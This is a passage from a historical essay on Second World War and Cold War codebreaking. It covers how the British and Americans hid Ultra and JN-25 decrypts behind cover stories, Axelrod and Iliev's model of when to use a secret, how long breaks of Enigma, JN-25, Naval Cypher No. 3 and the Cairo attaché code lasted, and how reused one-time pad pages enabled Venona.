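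Historians have much better evidence of the rivalry between the German cipher agencies than of the part rivalry played in Japan's decision. The Japanese army, navy and Foreign Ministry had separate codes, and the military did not share its war plans with the diplomats. The ministry's codebreaking section was weak. Toyoki Fukuda, who joined it in December 1940, recalled that he had three assistants for all the diplomatic codes of the German-speaking countries, and that only one of them was any good. The ministry needed outside help to test Purple properly. No request to the army or navy appears in the May messages, but Tokyo was unlikely to mention one in a telegram to an embassy.

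Replacing Purple would also have been difficult. It would have taken far fewer machines than replacing Enigma, but Japan had to deliver them to embassies on the other side of the world, and both ends of a link had to change at the same time. When Oshima sent his warning, a courier could still travel between Tokyo and Berlin by rail through the Soviet Union. Seven weeks later Germany attacked the Soviet Union and closed that route, and after Pearl Harbor anything bulky for the Berlin embassy had to go by submarine or by a ship that could get past the Allied blockade.

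## How could decrypts be used without revealing their source?

Acting on a decrypted message, unlike merely reading it, may show the sender that someone else has read it. If aircraft sink a supply ship far out at sea, its owners will want to know how the aircraft found it. The British therefore limited who could see decrypts, disguised their source, and tried to give the enemy another explanation for any action based on them.

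### The British rules

Commanders received Ultra through special liaison units, small teams of signals staff who answered to British intelligence rather than to the commanders they served. F. W. Winterbotham, whose 1974 book made Ultra famous, organised the units. A unit deciphered each message from England, showed it to the commander and a few approved officers, then took it back and destroyed it. Deutsch notes that these messages were sent in a one-time pad cipher, which uses a random key as long as the message and never reuses it, so codebreakers have no pattern to exploit.

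The approved officers could not quote a decrypt in their own messages. They had to turn it into an ordinary order that some other source could explain. They were also supposed to avoid places where the enemy might capture them.

The Germans gave away their source in 1943, when the U-boat command sent its submarines a signal revealing that its information came from British dispatches. The British read the signal, and according to Deutsch it convinced them, after years of refusing to believe it, that the Germans could read their naval ciphers.

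Early in the war, the British attributed decrypts to "Boniface", a secret agent who did not exist. Churchill liked the name because if German intelligence came across it, they would assume he was relying on a master spy. But the cover story also misled British officers who did not know the secret. Many of them distrusted agents' reports, so they gave accurate decrypts too little weight.

Intelligence staff could also use a decrypt without passing it on. If it confirmed intelligence from an agent or a photograph, they could give commanders some other reason to trust that intelligence. The commanders then acted on a source the enemy already expected them to have.

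Secrecy could make a decision hard to defend. Winterbotham claimed that Air Chief Marshal Dowding, who led Fighter Command in the Battle of Britain, lost his post because he could not tell his critics what he had learned from Ultra. The claim is doubtful because Hinsley found that Ultra was of no value in that battle.

### Giving the enemy something to see

Decrypts often gave the routes and sailing times of the ships that supplied Rommel in North Africa. Before attacking a convoy, the British sent an aircraft to fly within sight of it, so that the sailors could blame the aircraft for the attack. The British also sent aircraft to places where they expected to find nothing, because the airmen might otherwise have wondered why they found convoys so often.

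Bad weather could make it impossible for an aircraft to sight a convoy before an attack. In one much-repeated story, the British sank a convoy from Naples without first sending an aircraft, then radioed congratulations to an imaginary agent there, hoping the Germans would read the message. The story may have been embellished, but the ruse is the same as Boniface, in that it credits the intelligence to an invented agent.

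Meyer writes that the Allies usually used aircraft to cover attacks on U-boats in this way too, but that they did not follow the procedure perfectly at the U-boat rendezvous of 1943.

The British also tried leaving some targets alone. In June 1941 the Admiralty knew where to find the ships that supplied German raiders and U-boats in the Atlantic. It decided to spare two of them, *Gedania* and *Gonzenheim*, so that the losses would look less complete. British warships then came across both by chance, and neither escaped. When the German navy reviewed its ciphers that October, the capture of *Gedania* was one of its concerns.

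Steering a convoy around a group of U-boats was less likely to reveal the codebreaking than sinking a ship, because a U-boat captain who saw no convoy couldn't tell that one had been diverted. Dönitz did eventually become suspicious, however.

People still believed the cover stories long after the war. Deutsch, a historian of the period, writes that historians had often relied on explanations that the keepers of Ultra invented to mislead the Germans. The historians could not allow for the missing decrypts because they did not know any existed.

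### Did Churchill sacrifice Coventry?

On the night of 14 November 1940, more than 500 German bombers attacked Coventry, an industrial city in the English Midlands. They killed hundreds of people and destroyed the medieval cathedral. Anglotopia (2025) interviewed Chris Smith, a historian at Coventry University, partly about the persistent claim that Churchill knew of the raid in advance and let it happen to protect Ultra.

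The claim goes back to Winterbotham, who wrote that he telephoned a warning to Downing Street at three o'clock that afternoon. According to the history blog Strange History (2015), Anthony Cave Brown presented the sacrifice as fact in *Bodyguard of Lies* (1975), and David Irving supported the claim in a 1991 book.

The surviving files suggest otherwise. The British knew from decrypts that the Germans were planning a major raid called "Moonlight Sonata", but the decrypts did not clearly identify the target. According to the International Churchill Society (2009), the scientist R. V. Jones received another decrypt early on 12 November which indicated a raid on Coventry, Wolverhampton and Birmingham. It did not mention Moonlight Sonata, and nobody connected the two. On the morning before the raid, the Air Ministry still expected an attack on London. A later article by the International Churchill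 Society (2013) states that the decrypts gave no clue to the target. This is slightly overstated, since one named Coventry, but an analyst would have had to realise that it referred to the same operation.

Jones received the same decrypts as Winterbotham and denied there was any message like the one Winterbotham described. He recalled travelling home that night wondering where the raid would be. Churchill returned to London that afternoon, which suggests he expected the bombers there.

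An organisation devoted to Churchill's memory has an obvious interest in clearing him, but N. E. Evans had already made the case against the story in a defence journal in 1976, and other historians, including Martin Gilbert, later agreed.

Sacrificing Coventry would also have been unnecessary, because the British could detect the radio beams that guided German bombers and could have blamed the beams for any warning they gave the city. They tried to jam the beams that night. The jamming failed, but they would hardly have attempted it if they had wanted to let the raid go ahead.

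The Week's *History detective* also rejects the story, although its author had heard it from people at the top of the intelligence establishment. Perhaps they believed it because the dilemma was real. British commanders did sometimes hold back for fear of exposing Ultra, but they usually looked for a way to act that could be explained by something else.

### The ambush of Admiral Yamamoto

The Americans took a much more conspicuous risk in April 1943. Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto commanded Japan's Combined Fleet and had planned the attack on Pearl Harbor. In the middle of the month, American codebreakers read a JN-25 message that gave the timetable for his visit on 18 April to bases near Bougainville, in the Solomon Islands. One of Yamamoto's staff officers later said that he had wanted to send the timetable by hand, but that a communications officer had assured him nobody could break a code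 introduced only at the beginning of April.

Admiral Chester Nimitz, who commanded the US Pacific Fleet, asked his intelligence officer, Edwin Layton, whether Japan could replace Yamamoto with anyone as good. Layton didn't think so, and Nimitz approved an ambush.

The fighters had to come from Guadalcanal, about 400 miles away. Sixteen flew a roundabout course low over the sea and met Yamamoto's aircraft over Bougainville almost exactly on schedule. They shot down his bomber and a second one carrying members of his staff.

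The Americans spread a story that coastwatchers, Allied observers hidden on Japanese-held islands, had seen Yamamoto board his aircraft. This was a weak cover story because the American fighters had taken off before he did. Japanese investigators did not know when the fighters had left, but they could have estimated the time fairly well from the distance and realized that no report of his departure could have reached Guadalcanal in time.

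The Americans were also bad at keeping quiet. On the way back, one of the pilots announced over an open radio channel that Yamamoto would not be dictating peace terms in the White House. The story spread among the forces in the South Pacific, and a war correspondent heard enough to write an article, which the censors stopped. But officials in Washington waited for Japan to announce the death, on 21 May, and so avoided revealing that they had known who was on board.

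Some Japanese officers suspected that JN-25 had been broken, but the navy decided that the code was secure. It kept using JN-25 with the usual periodic changes, and the Americans continued to read much of the traffic.

That outcome does not show that the risk was small, because the code may have survived by luck. Japan had already lost the initiative at Midway and Guadalcanal, so even a very able admiral could have given it only limited help. The Americans, meanwhile, were about to fight their way across the Pacific and would need to know where the Japanese fleet was. If Japan had replaced the code properly in May 1943, historians might now describe the ambush as an act of revenge that lost the Americans a valuable source of intelligence.

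### When is a secret worth risking?

Nimitz faced a problem that also arises with spies, double agents and new weapons. In *The Rational Timing of Surprise* (1979), the political scientist Robert Axelrod treated all of these, along with broken codes, as resources for surprise. Using one usually risks exposing it, so its owner must decide which event is important enough to justify the risk. Axelrod mentioned Coventry in a footnote as a possible case of a government holding back such a resource, but he also cited the historians Michael Howard and David Kahn, who disputed that account.

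He illustrated the choice with a dice game in which waiting for a good roll costs money. A player who acts on the first roll, whatever it is, gains $7 on average. Waiting for a three or higher raises the average gain to $8.25, but holding out for a six results in an average loss of $3. Waiting for a better opportunity can therefore be worthwhile, but the losses from waiting for the best one can exceed its value.

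Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, extended the idea to secret ways into a rival's computers. They give the value of such a secret as:

V = Pr(s ≥ T)(G(T) + wSV) + (1 − Pr(s ≥ T))wPV

- V is the total value of the secret to its owner, now and in the future.
- s is the stake, or what the owner would gain by using the secret in the current period, such as a year. The owner knows the current stake but not the later ones, only how likely each size of stake is.
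- T is the threshold. The owner uses the secret whenever the stake is at least T.
- Pr(s ≥ T) is the probability that the stake reaches the threshold.
- G(T) is the average gain on the occasions when the owner uses the secret.
- S is stealth, the probability that the secret will still work in the next period if the owner uses it now.
- P is persistence, the probability that it will still work in the next period if the owner does not use it now.
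- w is the discount factor. If w is 0.9, a gain in the next period counts for 90 per cent of the same gain today.

When the stake reaches the threshold, the owner collects the gain and keeps the secret with probability S. Otherwise the owner gains nothing and keeps it with probability P. Since V appears on both sides, Axelrod and Iliev solve for it:

V = Pr(s ≥ T)G(T) / [1 − wP + Pr(s ≥ T)w(P − S)]

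Suppose that a fair die sets the stake each year, w is 0.9, and persistence is 0.95. Suppose also that using the secret is risky, so stealth is only 0.2. An owner who acts on a four or more will act half the time and gain 5 on average. The value is then 0.5 × 5 / (1 − 0.855 + 0.5 × 0.675) = 2.5 / 0.4825, or about 5.18. The same calculation for every threshold gives:

| Threshold T | Chance of acting each year | Average gain G(T) | Value V if stealth is 0.2 | Value V if stealth is 0.8 |
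|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6/6 | 3.5 | 4.27 | 12.50 |
| 2 | 5/6 | 4.0 | 4.71 | **12.94** |
| 3 | 4/6 | 4.5 | 5.04 | 12.77 |
| 4 | 3/6 | 5.0 | **5.18** | 11.76 |
| 5 | 2/6 | 5.5 | 4.95 | 9.65 |
| 6 | 1/6 | 6.0 | 3.88 | 5.97 |

Raising stealth from 0.2 to 0.8 lowers the owner's best threshold for using the secret from four to two and makes the secret worth two and a half times as much.

At a stake of s, acting yields s + wSV and waiting yields wPV, so the owner should act when s is greater than w(P − S)V, the future value that acting puts at risk. With stealth of 0.2, this threshold is 0.9 × 0.75 × 5.18, or about 3.5, so the owner should act on a stake of four but not three. With stealth of 0.8, the threshold is only about 1.7.

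A reconnaissance flight over a convoy increased stealth by giving the attack that followed a visible cause, so the British could attack Rommel's supply ships again and again. Better cover lets the owner of a secret use it more often. In the dice example, a cover story that raises stealth from 0.2 to 0.8 lets the owner act on five rolls out of six instead of three.

Unlike stealth, greater persistence favours waiting. Axelrod and Iliev calculated the best threshold when stealth is always half of persistence. At a persistence of 0.1, the owner should act on any roll, because the secret will probably be useless next year. At 1.0, the owner should wait for a four or higher. This slightly supports Nimitz's decision, because the Japanese navy changed JN-25 regularly and he could not be sure of reading it later even if he let Yamamoto live.

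In war a few events matter far more than all the others. Axelrod and Iliev represent this with a die whose faces are 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32. With these stakes, stealth of 0.2 and the other figures unchanged, the formula gives a best threshold of 16 and a value of about 21.6. The owner should ignore four of the six faces, including the 8, even though 8 is higher than any roll of an ordinary die. To apply this model to the killing of Yamamoto, Nimitz would have needed to know whether the stakes were closer to 8 or to 16.

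A rival will leave a secret unused most of the time if using it would probably reveal it, so a long quiet period gives a potential victim only weak evidence that no such secret exists.

### What the model leaves out

An academic at the University of Kent objected that the 2014 model requires its user to guess at some probabilities and then "measure some unmeasurables", such as the effect of an attack. Axelrod and Iliev accept that the gains are hard to estimate, but they can offer benchmarks for software, such as the finding that attacks through previously unknown flaws lasted 312 days on average. Nimitz had no comparable record of how long a code stays in use after decrypts are used to kill an enemy admiral.

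Axelrod and Iliev's case studies are also weak tests of their model. One is Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges and escaped detection for 17 months. They judge that it had low persistence and fairly good stealth, which in the model favors early use, and it was apparently used early. But they made these judgments after the event. To explain why China used its computer espionage tools while the stakes were modest, they suggest that it may have expected the tools to expire soon, or to stay hidden from some targets. Because the estimates of persistence and stealth can both be revised, the model can fit almost any timing.

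Axelrod and Iliev's clearest criticism of a real decision is that China should have waited for something more important before halting its exports of rare earths, materials that electronics manufacturers need. China halted them in September 2010, during a dispute over a trawler captain whom Japan had detained, and Japan released him within three days. Japan, the United States and others then invested in production outside China, so China could not use the same threat again.

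For codebreaking, the formula's most serious omission is the effect of repeated use on stealth. It treats the tenth convoy that avoids a U-boat patrol as no more revealing than the first, but a suspicious officer who kept count would learn more from the tenth. An owner who has already aroused suspicion should raise the threshold for using the secret, and one whose enemy has just investigated and been reassured might reasonably lower it.

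The formula also allows only two choices, using a secret or not using it, but the British had more. They could reroute a convoy, attack after a sighting, attack without one, or spare two ships out of a group, and these options differed in how much they gained and how well they hid the source. The British could also lose only part of a secret, as when the fourth rotor stopped them from reading the U-boat messages.

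The model also leaves out other people who depend on the secret. If the ambush had convinced Japan that the Americans were breaking ciphers, Japan might have warned Germany. Nimitz would have borne only part of the resulting loss, because the British relied on reading Enigma messages far more than he did.

Finally, the owner of a secret in the model can tell whether it works, but the British could not always be sure that Ultra did. In early 1941 they read orders telling Rommel to wait until May before attacking, yet he attacked in March. According to Deutsch, the British had to wonder whether the Germans had discovered Ultra and were using it to deceive them. In fact, Rommel had ignored his orders. But if the Germans had known about Ultra, they could have kept using Enigma to send false plans, and Ultra would then have been worse for the British than having no decrypts.

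## How quickly was the advantage lost when ciphers changed?

Even a commander who never revealed Ultra could lose it overnight, because armed forces routinely replaced parts of their ciphers. Codebreakers usually regained access in nine days to about a year, since most changes left much of the old system in place. They did far worse when the other side replaced the whole system with a stronger one, as the Soviet Union did in 1927 and the American attaché in Cairo did in 1942.

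### Two more rotors and a repaired fault

The Poles had been reading Enigma for almost six years when the Germans issued two more rotors in December 1938, which raised the number of possible rotor orders from 6 to 60. A German mistake let the Poles work out the wiring of the new rotors. The SD, the Nazi Party's intelligence service, had adopted the rotors but still used an older procedure for its message keys, so Rejewski could apply his 1932 equations to SD messages.

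Knowing the wiring was not enough, because Zygalski's method needed 26 perforated sheets for each rotor order. The total required had risen from 156 sheets to 1,560, and the Poles had finished only two sets of 26. Their existing equipment could deal at best with the six old rotor orders, which came up on about one day in ten. Regular reading resumed only in January 1940, after a gap of about 13 months, once the British had made the missing sheets. Most of the delay came from a shortage of equipment.

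On 1 May 1940 the Germans stopped doubling the message key, and the sheets became useless. Bletchley lost the main air force key for about three weeks, including the start of the German attack on France. It recovered the key using an idea from John Herivel, a young mathematician there. Each morning an operator had to fix a ring of letters in a secret position on each rotor. Herivel guessed that a lazy operator would leave the rotors close to that position and use wherever they sat as the starting position for his first message. Operators sent the starting position unenciphered, so if several were lazy, their positions would cluster around the secret one. That left a few possibilities to test instead of 17,576. From the autumn Bletchley relied mainly on the improved bombes, which used cribs and did not need a doubled key, so the German change no longer mattered.

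### The U-boat blackout of 1942

Bletchley lost access to the Atlantic U-boats' messages for 315 days, from 1 February to 13 December 1942. Erskine's *Breaking Naval Enigma (Dolphin and Shark)* attributes the loss to Enigma's fourth rotor, a separate cipher for the U-boats (which Bletchley called Shark), and a new weather codebook, which left the codebreakers without cribs.

The fourth rotor was a smaller improvement than it sounds. Sale explains in *The Breaking of German Naval Enigma* that it had 26 positions but did not turn during a message. It also couldn't change places with the other rotors, so there were still 336 rotor orders rather than 3,024. At one of its positions, the machine behaved like a three-rotor Enigma so that U-boats could communicate with stations that had the old model.

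Once it had the weather codebook from U-559, Bletchley made hundreds of bombe runs and found that the U-boats sent their weather reports with the Enigma's fourth rotor in its neutral position. Testing a crib on 60 rotor orders therefore took about 17 hours of bombe time. If the U-boats had used all 26 positions of that rotor, the same test would have taken 26 × 17 = 442 hours, or about 18 days.

On 10 March 1943 the German navy issued a third edition of the weather codebook. Bletchley expected to lose the U-boat cipher Shark for several months, but was reading it again in nine days. U-559 had also yielded the short signal book, which U-boats used to report convoys, so these reports could supply cribs instead. By Erskine's count, Bletchley broke the cipher for 90 of the 112 days up to 30 June. Some keys in July and August took up to 26 days to break, but from September, with four-rotor bombes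 in Britain and America, the Allies generally needed less than 24 hours.

Erskine estimates that Shark decrypts probably helped save 500,000 to 750,000 tons of shipping in December 1942 and January 1943 alone. That gives some idea of the losses the blackout had caused, though any such figure depends on guessing which convoys the U-boats would otherwise have found.

### Better parts that arrived late

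Germany had other improvements that might have done more damage. The most promising was a reflector whose wiring the operator could change. One pair of letters was fixed, but he could pair the other 24 in about 3 × 10¹¹ ways. The codebreakers had always known the reflector's wiring when they used the bombes.

The German services introduced the new Enigma reflector unevenly, according to Meyer. The navy planned to use it in 1942 but never did. The army at first considered it too much trouble, then used it correctly late in the war, but only on a single key. In 1944 the air force fitted it for especially important messages and put the standard reflector back for routine ones. If both types of message used the same rotor order and plugboard settings, the codebreakers could recover those settings from the routine messages by their usual methods, which left only the new reflector's wiring to find.

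The air force also introduced the *Uhr* ("clock"), a dial that changed the plugboard connections without anyone moving the cables. Air force operators misused this too, and the Allies solved it. Officials eventually ordered 12,000 of the improved rotors that had been ready for production in early 1943, and these were nearly finished when the war ended.

Meyer thinks any one of several such changes could have ended the codebreaking. That would be plausible if all the services had adopted the change on the same day, but it is less plausible given that they introduced changes piecemeal.

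### JN-25 before and after Midway

JN-25 had two layers, which the Japanese navy could replace separately. A codebook of about 27,500 entries turned words and phrases into five-digit groups. A clerk then disguised each group by adding one of 30,000 random five-digit numbers from a second book, the additive book. He added digit by digit without carrying. In an invented example, the code group 32180 plus the additive 74625 gives 06705.

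NSA's *JN-25* (2021) lists a new codebook in December 1940 and new additive books about six months later, again in August 1941, and again on 4 December 1941. It says that each change put the Americans back virtually at the beginning. That overstates the effect of a new additive book, which did not alter what the code groups meant, so the codebreakers could keep the meanings they had worked out. However, before the August change they had recovered only about 2,000 groups, mostly numerals and stock phrases. A British unit in Singapore had recovered about as many in different parts of the book, so both sides doubled their knowledge by exchanging results.

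American codebreakers made their first useful breaks in January 1942. *The Breaking of JN-25 and its Impact in the War Against Japan* (Oleson, 2021) reports that by the spring they could intercept about 60 per cent of the messages and had the staff to analyse about 40 per cent of those. That is about 24 per cent of all messages. In a typical message, they could read only 10 to 15 per cent of the groups and inferred the rest.

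On 27 May, a week before the Battle of Midway, the Japanese navy replaced both books and the Americans could no longer read the code. They had only just worked out how the Japanese disguised dates, so they knew to expect the attack on 4 June. Until the battle, they depended on radio bearings and on traffic analysis, which means drawing conclusions from who is transmitting, where and how often. When they heard nothing from the Japanese carriers on 28 May, they concluded that the ships were at sea.

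The Americans kept their advantage after the Japanese navy changed its code, because a decrypted plan stays useful as long as the enemy follows it. They were also lucky that the change came late. The navy had scheduled it for 1 April but postponed it twice for unknown reasons, according to *Naval Base Melbourne*, an online article that cites two historians of the Pacific war. If the navy had kept to its schedule, the Americans would probably have lost the code before they could identify Midway as the target.

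The recovery was gradual and has no clear date. In August 1942 the Americans captured copies of the new code on Guadalcanal, but Japan replaced it that month, so the copies were useful mainly for reading old messages. By April 1943 the Americans were doing much better, and they read Yamamoto's timetable about two weeks after another change.

### How Germany lost Naval Cypher No. 3

German naval codebreakers also lost and regained access to British ciphers. The Naval Historical Society of Australia reports that by April 1940 they were reading up to 30 per cent of British naval transmissions. The British replaced their main systems that August, and the Germans had less success until June 1941, when Britain introduced Naval Cypher No. 3 for transatlantic communication. The Germans read this cipher throughout 1942 and could decipher 80 per cent of the messages by December, but British precautions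 ended their access on 15 December. They regained it in February 1943, and sometimes read convoy orders 10 to 20 hours before the ships changed course.

They were often much slower than that. A British list, *Confirmed Cases of Allied Cipher Compromise in 1942*, gives six cases in which information sent in No. 3 turned up in German messages. The delay ranged from 2 to 20 days, and in four of the six cases it was a week or more, too late for an ambush. These are only the cases the British could confirm, so the typical delay may have been different.

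Although the Allies were reading U-boat messages, they took months to prove that the Germans were reading Naval Cypher No. 3. *Compromise of Allied Codes and Ciphers by German Naval Communication Intelligence*, a US Navy study, says that American analysts became seriously worried on 18 February 1943, when the U-boat command rearranged several groups within 30 minutes and then successfully attacked a convoy. The Germans could have learned about a convoy in many ways, so the analysts needed a German message that matched a particular Allied one, but they did not receive most of the convoy routing orders. In mid-May they found three suspicious messages to U-boat groups, gained access to the convoy files and identified the Allied dispatches behind those messages. Naval Cypher No. 5 replaced No. 3 on 10 June.

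The Australian account says that this finally made British signals secure, but the US study reports familiar signs of trouble from September and one proven case in each of October and November. It also estimates that the Germans needed five to seven months, as well as luck and Allied mistakes, to make good progress against a new codebook.

That delay suggests how much a navy can gain by replacing its codebooks regularly. If a codebook stays in use for T months and the enemy needs R months to break it, the enemy can read it for at most (T − R)/T of its life. If R is six months, that share is 75 per cent for a book that lasts two years, 50 per cent for one that lasts a year, and zero for one that is replaced every six months.

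OP-20-G describes a secret German bulletin, captured by the Allies in 1944, which warned that if the enemy learned of the codebreaking and changed his cipher, he would destroy months or even years of work.

### Rommel's source in Cairo

In the autumn of 1941 Italian agents photographed a codebook in the American embassy in Rome. The American military attaché in Cairo, Colonel Bonner Fellers, used the same code to send Washington long reports on British strength and plans. The Italians gave the code to the Germans, who passed the contents of his reports to Rommel.

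This code had a second layer, a set of substitution tables that the Americans changed from time to time. Wilhelm Flicke, who evaluated decrypts for the German high command, recalls in *Supplement to the Report on the Decipherment of the Telegrams* (1949) that new tables sometimes put the codebreakers two or three weeks behind. They caught up each time because they still had the codebook. On 26 May 1942, which he gives as the start of Rommel's offensive, they deciphered a message that Fellers had sent that day.

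Flicke dates the first success to about December 1941. His more popular account, *The Lost Keys to El Alamein*, puts it in July, before the theft, but the CIA's editors warn that he tends to exaggerate. According to HistoryNet, the source lasted six months and 11 days, which fits a start in December.

Margaret Storey, a 24-year-old analyst at Bletchley, searched German messages for signs that the enemy was reading Allied ones. According to New Lines Magazine's *The Espionage That Won — and Almost Lost — the War at El Alamein*, she at first suspected an agent in the British headquarters. Then, on 10 June, Bletchley deciphered a German report that criticised British training "according to American ideas". The British warned Washington, where William Friedman wrongly replied that Cairo no longer used the suspect code. The War Department confirmed the leak by 16 June and ordered Fellers to change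 his cipher the next day, but the telegraph company failed to send the order for a week.

During that week Fellers told Washington that if Rommel meant to take the Nile Delta, this was the time. Rommel received the gist of the message and advanced into Egypt. He lost the source on 24 or 25 June.

Flicke gives the last day as 29 June and suspected two other causes. One was a German radio play, broadcast on 27 June, that included the American attaché in Cairo as a character. The other was a warning from the Vatican, and a telegram released by the NSA passes on such a warning. But Flicke did not know about Bletchley's investigation, and the head of Italian military intelligence dated the decline of the reports to 25 June, before the play was broadcast.

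Fellers now used a cipher machine. Flicke admits that the Germans still could not read its messages when their last troops left Tunisia in May 1943.

### When governments and authors published the secret

In 1927, Britain revealed that it could read Soviet diplomatic telegrams. The police had raided a Soviet trading company in London and found too little to justify breaking off relations with Moscow, so the prime minister, Stanley Baldwin, read deciphered telegrams to the House of Commons, and the government then published them. British ministers had hinted at such decrypts in 1920 and 1923, and the codebreakers had solved the ciphers that followed. This time the Soviet Union moved its diplomatic messages to one-time pads, and Britain could read almost none of them for the rest of the interwar period. It did later read many messages between Moscow and foreign communist parties, which were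 sent in weaker ciphers.

British accounts of the First World War had a similar effect in Germany. In 1923 Winston Churchill described in *The World Crisis* how the Russians had recovered a codebook from the German cruiser *Magdeburg* in 1914 and given it to Britain. The German navy had turned down Enigma in 1918 but adopted it in 1926. The order of events doesn't prove that the book caused the change, but German officers did remember the disclosures. Meyer quotes General Gimmler reminding his audiences late in the Second World War that the world had learned after 1918 what the enemy gained from deciphered German messages.

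The Americans lost no current source of intelligence when Herbert Yardley published his book in 1931, because the State Department had closed his office two years earlier. But the book pushed Japan towards cipher machines, which made his successors' work harder. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *A Brief History of Naval Cryptanalysis* states that Yardley also sold his knowledge to Japan, a charge that other historians dispute.

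After codebreaking secrets were published, Germany and Japan adopted machines that their rivals eventually broke, while the Soviet Union chose a system that is unbreakable when used correctly.

### How long each break lasted

| Case | How long it was read | What ended it | Reason for the change | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enigma, by the Poles | Almost 6 years | Two added rotors, December 1938 | Apparently routine | About 13 months for regular reading |
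| Enigma, main air force key | About 4 months | End of the doubled message key, May 1940 | Suspicion | About 3 weeks |
| U-boat Enigma | About 8 months | Fourth rotor and new weather codebook, early 1942 | Partly suspicion | 10½ months |
| U-boat Enigma | About 3 months | New weather codebook, March 1943 | Apparently routine | 9 days |
| JN-25 | About 5 months, in part | New codebook and additive book, May 1942 | Routine | Gradual, over some months |
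| Naval Cypher No. 3 | Up to 2 years, with a gap | New cipher, June 1943 | Proof | About 4 months, for isolated cases |
| Cairo attaché code | About 6 months | Cipher machine, June 1942 | Proof | None by May 1943 |
| Soviet diplomatic ciphers | About 7 years, with gaps | One-time pads, 1927 | Publication | Almost none before the war |
| Japanese diplomatic codes | Most of the 1920s | American office closed in 1929; Japan turned to machines after 1931 | Publication | Later in the 1930s |

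Cipher changes prompted by suspicion were not reliably more effective than scheduled ones. In May 1940 the Germans fixed a fault they had found and gained three weeks of security. The Japanese navy's scheduled change in May 1942 shut the Americans out for much longer because it replaced its codebook and its additive book at the same time.

Proof that a cipher had been broken was more effective, because it persuaded people to go to the trouble of changing systems. Meyer observes that this generally takes a shock. In 1942 the British captured a German intercept unit in North Africa. Its papers showed what the Germans had been reading, so the British army changed all its systems. The German and Japanese officers who worried about Enigma and Purple never received evidence that good.

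Codebreakers recovered from smaller changes because some of their knowledge remained useful. An Enigma key lasted a day, but the rotor wiring that Rejewski found in 1932 was still useful in 1945. Turing's method of testing a crib, a guess at part of a message's text, worked with any known wiring. The codebreakers also learned what the enemy was likely to say. The naval keys captured in the summer of 1941 had run out by August, but after two months of reading German naval messages, Bletchley knew enough about them to find the August keys by analysis.

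Codebreakers who knew how a cipher worked still needed cribs (guessed plaintext) and machine time to read messages sent in it. For most of 1942, Bletchley understood the four-rotor Enigma but could not read its messages. Knowing how the cipher worked did not help at all against a properly used one-time pad.

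## What did Cold War codebreaking show about who finds out?

The Soviet Union had encrypted its diplomatic messages with one-time pads since 1927, but during the Second World War it issued some pages twice. That mistake let American and British codebreakers read parts of about 3,000 messages, in an operation they eventually named Venona. Soviet agents told Moscow about the work while it was still going on. The CIA got its first official briefing in 1953, and the American government told the public in 1995, so Moscow knew long before many people on the codebreakers' own side.

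### How a repeated page exposed two messages

In the Soviet system, as in JN-25, a clerk encoded a message with a codebook and then added random digits without carrying. But the Soviet clerk took his digits from a one-time pad. As long as nobody used a page twice, every possible message of that length fitted the cipher text equally well.

Suppose that two clerks use the same page. The numbers here are invented:

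| | First message | Second message |
|---|---|---|
| Code group | 4182 | 7309 |
| Digits from the pad | 5563 | 5563 |
| Cipher text sent | 9645 | 2862 |

The codebreaker subtracts one cipher text from the other, digit by digit and without borrowing, so 6 − 8 gives 8 and 9645 − 2862 = 7883. Subtracting the two code groups directly gives the same answer, 4182 − 7309 = 7883. The pad cancels out, as the key stream did with the two long Tunny messages from Vienna.

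The codebreaker now guesses one of the two groups. If the second is 7309, the first must be 7883 + 7309 = 4182. A single result proves little, but over a whole page a correct guess keeps producing groups that are common in other messages, while a wrong one soon produces groups that rarely occur.

The Americans first had to find two messages that shared a page, in a collection that eventually reached 700,000 messages. They had no Soviet codebook, so they also had to work out what the code groups meant. Most of the traffic concerned trade, especially American war supplies to the Soviet Union. According to a classified history by Robert Louis Benson and Cecil Phillips (NSA 1995), the codebreakers wanted the trade messages only because some shared pages with messages of the KGB, the Soviet intelligence and security service.

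The reason the Soviet cipher office duplicated pages is unknown. *Venona* (Hatch, 2022) suggests that the office was under pressure as the German army approached Moscow. The office distributed the copies cleverly enough that its own clerks did not notice.

### What the messages revealed

Two people began the work at Arlington Hall on 1 February 1943. One of them, Gene Grabeel, had been a schoolteacher a few weeks earlier. That autumn Lieutenant Richard Hallock, an archaeologist in peacetime, found the weakness in the trade messages. Phillips and his colleagues broke into another of the ciphers in November 1944 without knowing that it belonged to the KGB. Meredith Gardner, a linguist, then began to reconstruct the codebook. On 20 December 1946 he read part of a two-year-old message listing the leading scientists working on the atomic bomb.

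According to NSA's *Venona Story* (2019), a short public history, the codebreakers did all this without a captured codebook. They had a photocopy of a partly burned codebook from 1945, but did not recognise its connection with the KGB messages until 1953, after another break by analysis.

How much they could read depended on how many pages the Soviet cipher office had duplicated:

| Messages | Share that could be read |
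|---|---|
| KGB, New York to Moscow, 1942 | 1.8% |
| KGB, New York to Moscow, 1943 | 15% |
| KGB, New York to Moscow, 1944 | 49% |
| KGB, Washington to Moscow, 1945 | 1.5% |
| Soviet naval intelligence, Washington and Moscow, 1943 | About 50% |

Even a "readable" message often had long gaps, because a passage enciphered with a page that nobody had reused stayed secure.

The messages referred to several hundred people in the United States as agents or contacts of Soviet intelligence, mostly under cover names. The FBI used the messages to identify Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked on the atomic bomb, in the summer of 1949, and Julius Rosenberg in June 1950. Many of the others remain unidentified. NSA warned in its classified history that being named in the messages did not prove that someone had knowingly helped the Soviet Union.

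The Venona codebreakers read almost every message years late, so their work could not have guided a convoy or warned of an attack. They were still working on messages from the 1940s when the programme closed in 1980. But old messages could be valuable, because a spy who was active in 1944 might still have been in place in 1949.

### Weisband and Philby

The KGB had limited information about the American effort as early as 1944, according to Elizabeth Bentley, a Soviet courier who went to the FBI the next year. Around the beginning of 1945, a KGB agent named William Weisband joined Arlington Hall's Russian section. Weisband, who was born in Egypt and spoke fluent Russian, helped colleagues with translations, which gave him a reason to see almost everything. Gardner remembered Weisband looking over his shoulder while Gardner worked out the list of atomic scientists. But Katurah McDonald, one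 of the first analysts on the Soviet messages, was not told that Gardner was reading the KGB's, and she later told him how disappointed she was.

The decrypts helped to expose Weisband. In 1949 the FBI used them to identify a KGB agent named Amadeo Sabatini, who led its investigators to Jones York, an aircraft worker in California. York told them in April 1950 about a Soviet contact he had met in 1941, and he identified the man as Weisband.

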